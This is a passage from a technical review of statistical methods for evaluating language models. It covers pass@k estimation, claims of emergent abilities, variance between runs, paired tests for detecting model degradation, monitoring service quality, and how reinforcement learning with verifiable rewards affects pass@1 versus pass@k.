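However, r/K is biased upwards, because a lucky early pass produces a very high estimate. With r = 1 and p = 0.01, the average estimate is 0.047, more than four times the true value. With r = 2, it is about 0.019. The unbiased alternative is (r − 1)/(K − 1), which requires r to be at least 2. The bias matters less for a trend across models than for the level of a score, because the ratio of the average estimate to the true value changes slowly with p.

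Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found that small models often had a success probability of around one in 100,000, which would show up as zero on an ordinary test. As models grew, this probability rose predictably, following exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. We would expect this if the model's error on each token falls as a power of N and every token has to be right.

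They fitted the curve to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the largest model's score. On the HumanEval programming problems, the forecast was 5.987% and the measured score 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. That match must be partly luck, since one or two passes per problem cannot measure a score that precisely. In the other three comparisons, the same method was off by about 2%, 3% and 19%. The forecasts are still useful for scores that mostly look like noise on an ordinary test.

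On five of eight tasks that tested whether models could pick up unusual patterns from a few examples, p rose faster and faster relative to the curve as models grew. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They prove that requiring several correct steps can't explain it. If success at each step follows the curve, success at all of them grows more slowly than the curve predicts, because the hardest step eventually determines the rate of growth. They suggest that large models contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. They say they tested this idea only superficially, and each task had just 20 questions.

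PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses among four options already has p = 0.25. These questions provide the strongest evidence against a purely metric-based explanation.

### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and repeatedly tested them on 12 sets of questions during training. On eight sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

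Two of the four sets were the multiple-choice exams MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese). Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option on these exams, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, the value for a model that gives each of four options the same probability. A model can reach 0.75 by becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning anything about the right ones, which is a good reason to be careful with the Brier score results of Schaeffer and colleagues.

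The other two sets were school mathematics problems in English and Chinese that take several correct steps to solve. Du and colleagues report no continuous metric for them, so a curve like s¹⁰ could still explain why scores stayed flat for so long.

It is less clear what the models learned at the turning point on the exams. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue that jumps on MMLU come largely from learning to answer in the required format. They reset the last layers of a small Qwen model to random weights and retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At a 10% share, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other scoring 25% or more. When the share exceeded 20%, nearly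 all copies scored at least as well as guessing.

The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the pass mark had not created them. They saw the same split among hundreds of small models trained to add long numbers. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with model size, as did the average score of successful runs. If a researcher trains only one model of each size, the improvement can look sudden or smooth depending on the random seeds.

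Pass@k measures the chance involved in repeated attempts by one trained model, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Training adds another level of chance, because p is uncertain beforehand and, near a jump, may turn out very low or fairly high. More attempts with one model give a better estimate of its p, but they don't show how another training run would have turned out.

Two other 2025 studies, summarised by Berti and colleagues, give conflicting evidence on whether performance jumps sharply. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found that, below a certain model size or share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the facts. This threshold also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure. Sun and Wang analysed leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six others, and found no sharp jump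 on any benchmark. But their models came from many developers with different training methods. If each family jumps at a different size, pooling them would produce a smooth curve.

The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues on tasks with long exact answers, where the metric probably accounts for much of the apparent jump, but it doesn't show that every jump is an artefact. A sudden rise in pass@1 is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, unless a measure with partial credit shows the same rise.

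### Which k suits which tasks

A metric tracks gradual change best when its values are well away from both 0% and 100%. The table shows where this holds for a single task.

| Metric | p at which the score is 10% | p at which the score is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| pass@10 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| pass@100 | 0.0011 | 0.023 |
| pass^10 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Improvements on hard tasks are often proportional, such as a doubling of p. A small proportional change in p moves pass@k in proportion to p times the slope of the curve, or kp(1 − p)^(k−1), which is largest at p = 1/k. So pass@10 responds most to tasks with p around 0.1, and pass@100 to tasks with p around 0.01. If p is usually above one half, pass@1 is a better choice, and above about 0.8, pass^10 is too.

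A large k has a statistical advantage on a mixed benchmark that it lacks on a single task. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks with 20 attempts each, where the success probability p stays at 0.5 on half the tasks and rises from 0.01 to 0.02 on the other half. Pass@1 rises by 0.5 points, but the difference between the two measurements has a standard error of about 1.2 points, almost all of it from the tasks that did not change. Pass@10 rises by 4.4 points with a standard error of about 2.4. The easier tasks add almost no noise to pass@10 because their score is already almost 1.

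The same flatness would hide a decline on those tasks. If their p fell from 0.6 to 0.5 instead, with the hard tasks unchanged, pass@1 would fall by 5 points and pass@10 by only 0.04. An evaluator who knows in advance which tasks are hard does not have to choose between the two risks. Pass@1 on the 50 hard tasks alone rises by 1 point with a standard error of about 0.54, so the improvement is as easy to detect as with pass@10 on the whole benchmark.

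## Measured changes in success probability between model versions

### How far apart two runs of the same system can be

Evaluators often compare two versions of a model by running each of them once on a benchmark. Even an unchanged system gets a different score on its second run. If the benchmark has T tasks and attempts are independent, the variance of a single run's score is

[average of p(1 − p)]/T.

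Tasks that the system nearly always passes or nearly always fails add almost no noise, so most of the noise comes from tasks in between.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of an agent's ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. On 500 tasks, 1.5 points corresponds to an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11, where p is the agent's probability of solving a given task. That is less than half the value of 0.25 that would result if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

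At temperature zero, the standard deviation was higher for four of the six combinations of model and agent software and lower for none. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler software, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2. Such increases may be due to chance, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.1. Two single runs of an unchanged system will therefore differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. To find out how many runs would settle a comparison, Bjarnason and colleagues used a standard power calculation,

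runs per version = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table shows the results for the lowest, median and highest σ they observed.

| True gain in pass@1 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
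| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many attempts. At the median σ, a gain of 2 points takes 4,500 attempts per version to confirm, and a gain of 1 point takes 18,000. These figures account for noise from the attempts but not from the choice of tasks.

A single run of each model can rank them wrongly even when one is better on average. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on a continuous scale. They ran each of three agents 52 times with one model and 52 times with a larger model from the same family. The larger model's average score was higher by 7.1 standard errors, so the improvement is well established, but it was smaller than one standard deviation of the scores from identical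 runs. A comparison of one run from each model would have favored the smaller model 28% of the time.

### A paired test for small declines

An evaluator can detect smaller changes by looking at the tasks on which the two versions' results differ. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for engineers who want to know whether a model has lost accuracy after they made it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits.

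Suppose the original version alone passes b tasks and the changed version alone passes c tasks. All other tasks cancel out, so the score has fallen by (b − c)/T. If the two versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads. This is a one-sided version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

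Kübler and colleagues applied it to several Llama models from 2024, using 25,282 benchmark questions for the 8B model and 20,282 for the 70B model. The attention cache in the table is the memory that holds a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Change to the model | Only the original passed | Only the changed version passed | Change in score (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
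| 8B, none (second run) | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.03 |

About 9% of all questions flipped in both the second and third rows, but the flips went mostly in one direction only in the third. The number of flips alone is therefore a poor sign of degradation. An earlier rule of thumb treats a flip rate of 5% or more as a warning. It would have flagged the harmless change in the second row and missed the degradation in the last row, where the rate was 4.2%.

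The smallest decline that the test can detect depends on the flip rate and the number of questions. When the versions are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the flip rate divided by T. For the 70B model this is 0.14 points, so a true decline of about 0.36 points has an 80% chance of being detected. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would need a decline of about 1.2 points for the same chance of detection.

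Kübler and colleagues say that their tests can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3% to real degradation. That claim is too strong for the last row, since a p-value of 0.03 for one of 17 tested model variants could easily be chance. However, the 8B model clearly declined after the same change, which makes a real effect more plausible.

Smaller benchmarks are less precise. Two runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified give different results on about 22% of the 500 tasks, which is twice the average p(1 − p). With one run of each version, the paired test would reliably detect only declines of about 5 percentage points or more.

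More attempts per task help evaluators measure a change between versions, but they do not count as extra tasks. Kübler and colleagues average the results of the attempts at each task, then compare the overall difference between versions with the differences they get by randomly swapping the two versions' results within each task. They tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with 24 attempts at each question of a science test and a mathematics contest. An 8-bit cache changed the score by 0.16 points (p = 0.39), while limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context lowered it by 7 points (p = 0.00001). The same procedure would work with each task's estimated pass@k or pass^k in place of its pass rate.

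They also propose dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. In ten runs of the 8B model at a temperature of 0.3, 5,604 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions always had the same outcome. Removing them made the test almost half as long and kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the 8-bit cache caused. However, a new version may fail questions that the old one always passed, and the shortened test would miss those failures.

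### Gains and losses that cancel out

If a new version improves on some tasks and gets worse on others to the same extent, a paired test of the overall score shows no change in the average. To detect the changes on individual tasks, evaluators have to estimate the success probability p separately for each task, which takes many attempts.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured changes in success probability across three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model made 50 attempts at each of 900 items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

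They counted an item as reliably improved or worsened if its pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the difference in passes was statistically significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. If the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, they called the item practically equivalent. The remaining items were inconclusive.

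| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in pass@1 (points) | Items improved | Items worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In the first row, the score rose by 7.3 points, although the newer version was clearly less likely to solve six of the 100 problems. The two versions' success rates were practically equivalent on another 59 problems, and the comparison was inconclusive on 18. Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol. In all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark, some items improved and others worsened.

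To check that these changes were not noise, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 results for each item, then randomly reassigned them to the two models and repeated the whole classification 1,000 times. For every combination, at least 95% of these shuffles produced no changed items. The correction is designed to achieve that rate when no item has changed, so this result is only weak reassurance. The 5% limit on false findings is more useful. Neither safeguard accounts for the timing of the tests. Xu and Wu queried the models one after another over two weeks, so a temporary fault in OpenAI's service during one phase would have looked like a difference between versions.

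The study can detect large changes but not small ones. Detecting a fall in p from 0.60 to 0.50 takes about 385 attempts per version, so with 50 attempts most such items would be inconclusive. The shares in the table are higher than they would be on many popular benchmarks because Xu and Wu looked for benchmarks with many items of medium difficulty. They rejected GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval because the models nearly always passed or nearly always failed most of the sampled items.

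The size of the decline on IFBench depends on the grader. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under the strict grader and by 0.04 points under the loose one, which ignores some surface formatting. Among the 15,000 answers from each model, the number with wrong content hardly changed, from 4,528 to 4,534, while format failures rose from 771 to 1,352. These failures matter to a program that must read the answers, but a human reader might not notice them.

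Xu and Wu report that single attempts would have detected none of the 457 reliable changes, which is inevitable because one result from each model can never reach statistical significance. Their comparison of one randomly chosen attempt per model is more informative. The outcome flipped in the right direction for 207 of the 457 changed items, flipped in the wrong direction for 18, and stayed the same for 232. About half of all flips occurred on items without a reliable change in that direction.

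Evaluators can't do any of this analysis if they keep only the totals. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of four open model families on questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected from chance, and almost half of the changes were declines. But they did not keep the results for individual questions, so nobody can run a paired test or check which questions changed.

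### A measure of change from psychotherapy research

Psychologists use the reliable change index to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied it to language models by treating each benchmark question as a patient and its pass rate in ten attempts as the patient's score:

index = (new pass rate − old pass rate)/S.

S is the estimated standard error of the difference, and an index beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% reliably improved and 12.7% reliably worse.

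These shares are probably too high, because Cacioli uses the same S for every question in a pair. S is small because the model always or never got most questions right, so those questions had almost no noise. For the Llama pair, S is 0.085, so a difference of two passes in ten counts as reliable. But if p is 0.5 in both versions, a difference of at least two passes occurs half the time by chance. A difference of four or more occurs only 12% of the time, and most of the reported changes were at least that large (71% for Llama and 84% for Qwen). Many of the changes are therefore probably real, although the exact share is uncertain.

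Cacioli also gives results that exclude questions on which both versions had a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. This removed 1,048 questions for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen, and raised the share of Qwen questions that changed from 28% to 86%. The share rose mainly because most of the excluded questions showed no change. The exclusion can also remove questions with p between 0 and 1, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a p as high as 0.26.

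The exclusion also exaggerates the tendency of low pass rates to rise and high ones to fall. Among the remaining Llama questions with an old pass rate of 20% or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those with an old pass rate of 80% or more, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes much of this to regression toward the middle. An unusually low pass rate is partly bad luck, so it will tend to rise next time even if p stays the same. The exclusion adds to this effect because a question that the old model never passed stays in the analysis only if the new model passed it at least once. A second set of ten answers from the old model would have shown how much of the pattern arises without any change of version. The concentration of Llama's declines in physics and Qwen's in law is better evidence of real changes, because regression doesn't easily explain it.

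In a permutation check on Qwen, Cacioli shuffled the version labels and obtained a threshold of 299 questions. The 306 improved questions exceeded it but the 254 worsened ones did not, and Cacioli concludes that chance could have produced that many declines. However, 299 is almost exactly the threshold one would get by tossing a coin to decide whether each of the 560 changed questions improved or worsened. The check therefore seems to test whether improvements outnumber declines, not whether the changes are noise, so it is weak evidence that the declines are due to chance. For Llama, Cacioli gives two incompatible counts of changed questions, 591 and 426. Improvements and declines both exceed the threshold with the first count, but neither does with the second.

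Cacioli also compared the index with a single answer to each question at temperature zero. For Llama, the single answers missed 179 of 425 reliably changed questions, or 42%. Of the 329 questions on which they flipped, 83, or 25%, showed no reliable change. Cacioli describes this as 25% of unchanged questions, but the 83 questions are only about 5% of the unchanged ones. The 42% is rough because there are doubts about the index and p may differ at temperature zero. Xu and Wu found a similar result, with single attempts failing to show the right direction for 55% of changed items.

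### Repeated checks and false alarms

Providers often change a model's software without changing its name, so some evaluators test the same service repeatedly. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 52 independent weekly tests of an unchanged model have a 93% chance of producing at least one. This is the pass@k formula, with a false alarm in place of a pass. Adding each week's results to the earlier ones and testing the total lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, because successive tests share most of their data. That chance still rises to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten.

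An alarm also needs a threshold that allows for normal variation. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose blocking any update that falls short in any risk category, such as security or output format. In a small trial with 25 prompts, code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a hidden change in the service. An unchanged model with p between 0 and 1 would often produce the same result. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that calibrating them is an open problem.

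Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the results because their error rates account for them. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, each result adds to a running total. Suppose an evaluator draws tasks at random from a benchmark where pass@1 used to be 0.60, and wants to know whether it has dropped to 0.50. Each pass adds log(0.50/0.60), or −0.18, and each failure adds log(0.50/0.40), or 0.22. The evaluator concludes that pass@1 has dropped if the total reaches 2.77, and that it has not if the total reaches −1.56. These thresholds limit the chance of a false alarm to about 5% and the chance of missing the decline to about 20%, even though the evaluator looks after every attempt. The test takes about 90 attempts on average if the decline is real and 70 if it is not. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 150.

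A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is more suitable for monitoring without a fixed end. It uses the same running total but resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, so months of good results can't offset a later decline. With an alarm at 5, the example would produce a false alarm roughly once every 8,000 attempts and detect a drop to 0.50 after roughly 200. A drop of one percentage point instead of ten would take about a hundred times as many attempts to detect. The calculation assumes independent attempts. Temporary faults that affect many attempts at once can make the total jump and trigger alarms more often.

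Slow declines are easiest to miss when evaluators compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose five updates in a row each lower pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified by one point. With nine runs per version, evaluators would more likely than not miss each drop. If they compared the latest version with the original, the decline would be five points, which two runs of each are usually enough to detect.

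### Declines that ordinary evaluations missed

A fault that affects only some requests can be hard to see in an average. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug at first sent 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

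Misdirecting 0.8% of requests could have lowered pass@1 by at most 0.8 points, even if every one of those requests had failed. Detecting a drop that small on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would take more than 50 runs before and after the change. Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The company decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where routing errors would show up.

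The average also understated the effect on individual users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had one poor answer after another. Retrying would have helped these users less than the formula for independent attempts predicts, because their attempts shared a hidden condition.

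Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from 2026, in which three changes to Claude Code in March and April made it worse and the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. One change was an instruction to keep answers short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. The other two changes were a lower default level of reasoning and a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A benchmark that always starts a new session can't detect such a bug, no matter how many attempts it includes.

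User complaints led to both investigations, but they are not a reliable measure of decline either. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse, the company's engineers found several smaller problems but no single large cause. Users' standards also change. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. A company that relied on complaints alone could therefore conclude that a model had declined when its success probabilities had not changed.

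## What reinforcement learning does to pass@1 and pass@k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the main way developers raise a model's pass@1 in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a task several times, and an automatic grader gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

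GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, scores each attempt against the others at the same task. The score is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task in that step.

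The average reward on a task equals the success probability p, so this training directly optimizes pass@1, but its effect on pass@k is much less obvious.

### The crossover

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 as base models, which had learned only to predict text. Other experiments covered programming and problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

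Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. With 821 problems, each pass@256 score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the drop after 150 steps could easily be chance, but the drop after 450 steps is probably real.

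From results like these, Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and adds few or no new ones. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Training increased the number of problems with a pass rate near 1, but also the number with a pass rate of exactly 0. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model would have been quite likely to write them, but this test covered only two problems, so it is weak evidence about solutions in general.

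Their tables also contain exceptions to the crossover. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with six algorithms. Three of the resulting models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the 821 test problems, and all six did on MATH500, a set of easier problems. The margins were at most 1.2 points, so these results look more like ties than gains.

### How a gain in pass@1 can reduce coverage

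Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose 60% of tasks require one method and 40% another, and the model can't tell which from the question. If it picks a method at random, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If it always uses the more common method, its pass@1 rises to 60%, but its pass@8 is also 60%. Training on single attempts rewards the second strategy.

Researchers call this sharpening. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that neither metric alone can reveal it.

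Less random output only partly explains the trained model's lower pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its choice of tokens was about as random as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. In the example with two methods, a higher temperature would vary the wording more but might not bring back a method the model had stopped using.

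### Requiring correct reasoning as well as a correct answer

Most mathematics tests check only the final answer, so a base model can get credit for a lucky result. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this explains the crossover. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a pass only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning behind it) are correct.

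Under ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, consistent with what Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the answers. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found correct solutions too. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

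Wen and colleagues also explain how grading only the final answer can reward sound reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and are right 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Attempts with sound reasoning score above this, at 0.9 on average, and the others score below it, at 0.1, so training favours sound reasoning. The argument fails on any task where a shortcut reaches the right answer as often as sound reasoning does. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

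These results weaken the case that the base model reasons better on hard mathematics, but they don't fully explain the crossover. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests. They also read solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On a version of AIME 2024 without easily guessed problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are tiny, and the model was smaller than the one Wen and colleagues tested.

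CoT-Pass@K also depends on its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that assessed far more solutions than people could read. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and reviewed some of its decisions by hand. The metric may still put a base model that skips steps at a disadvantage, because incomplete reasoning counts as incorrect.

### Longer and broader training

Some studies of longer training report solutions that the base model did not find. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) reports new reasoning patterns, but also some loss of pass@k. It suggests that earlier experiments may have covered a single subject and stopped before the model could really explore. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems.

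These findings show that RLVR can sometimes raise pass@k at large k. But more steps alone are not enough, since the model that Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps lost coverage as training continued. Their training set had only 2,000 problems from one subject, and a wider range of tasks may matter as much as longer training.

### How reliably the trained models succeed

Dragoi and colleagues examined the same dispute using Cover@τ, the share of tasks with a success probability of at least τ. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five methods on five topics from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, and tested it on different kinds of problems from those in training. KL-Cov in the table penalises the updates most likely to make the model's output less varied. GRPO-Unlikeliness gives extra reward to correct solutions that the model was unlikely to produce.

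| Method | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% |
| GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% |
| GSPO | 18.00% | 20.26% | 15.36% |
| PPO | 18.38% | 22.66% | 13.68% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.02% | 20.94% | 11.94% |
| KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% |

KL-Cov more than doubled the share of problems that the model solves in at least 20% of attempts, and raised the share it solves in at least 80% of attempts from about 1% to 23%. Problems solved in at least 80% of attempts account for at least 18.7 of the trained model's 28.3 points of pass@1, but at most 1.1 of the base model's 8.3.

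The order of the other methods depends on the threshold. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, has the lowest Cover@0.2 of the five trained models but the second-highest Cover@0.8. On a separate set of integration problems, GRPO leads on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, while KL-Cov leads on Cover@0.8. The table gives no standard errors, and three of the methods are within about half a point of each other on pass@1, so the exact order is uncertain, though KL-Cov's lead on OMEGA is much larger.

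The table is consistent with the crossover, because pass@k at large k depends on thresholds much lower than 0.2. For k = 1,024, half of the weight lies below τ = 0.0007. On the probability problems in OMEGA, Dragoi and colleagues found that the base model did best at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. They attribute much of its lead to guessing among few possible answers. Whatever the cause, a lead that depends on success rates below 1% is of little use to someone who can make only ten attempts.

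### A comparison on business tasks

Most of these experiments used small models from 2024 and 2025 on mathematics. A newer comparison uses an agent that works with business software. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO, using the checks from Thinkingbox, their benchmark environment, as the reward. The model's pass@1 on the 507 tasks rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the original and trained models task by task, with 20 attempts per task.

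| Scenario | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 0.534 | 0.627 | 62 | 24 |
| Car insurance | 0.479 | 0.565 | 58 | 28 |
| Consulting | 0.457 | 0.545 | 57 | 30 |
| Retail | 0.640 | 0.679 | 45 | 16 |
| Banking support | 0.479 | 0.624 | 69 | 28 |

After training, pass@1 rose in all five scenarios, but the overall differences at pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically significant. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Their estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 also rose.

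In banking support, 69 tasks improved, 28 got worse and 7 did not change. Some of these changes are noise, since 20 attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's pass rate. On 46 of the 104 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. If the true pass rates had not changed, we would expect about five such tasks, although these intervals are only approximate.

The set of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts also changed somewhat, even though pass@20 stayed nearly constant. Before training, the model failed all 20 attempts on 54 tasks. The trained model also failed every attempt on 35 of these, but passed at least once on the other 19. Since pass@20 hardly moved, the trained model must have failed every attempt on a similar number of tasks that the original had solved at least once. Many of these changes could be due to chance.

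A nonsignificant result does not prove that coverage stayed the same. If about 19 tasks moved in each direction, the standard error of the change in pass@20 is about 1.2 points, so the test could have missed a true gain or loss of 2 points. The original model's pass@20 was already 89%, which left little room for improvement.

### Training on pass@k itself

If rewarding single attempts can reduce coverage, one possible remedy is to reward groups of attempts. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Since the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), the chain rule gives, for one task,

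∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p.

Since ∇p is the gradient of pass@1 for that task, training on pass@k multiplies each task's usual gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1). The table shows this weight for k = 8 and the chance that all 16 attempts in a batch fail.

| p | Weight for k = 8 | Chance of no pass in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.3% |
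| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.002% |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | practically 0 |

The weights give hard tasks more influence than they have in pass@1 training, and a task has almost no influence once the model solves it half the time.

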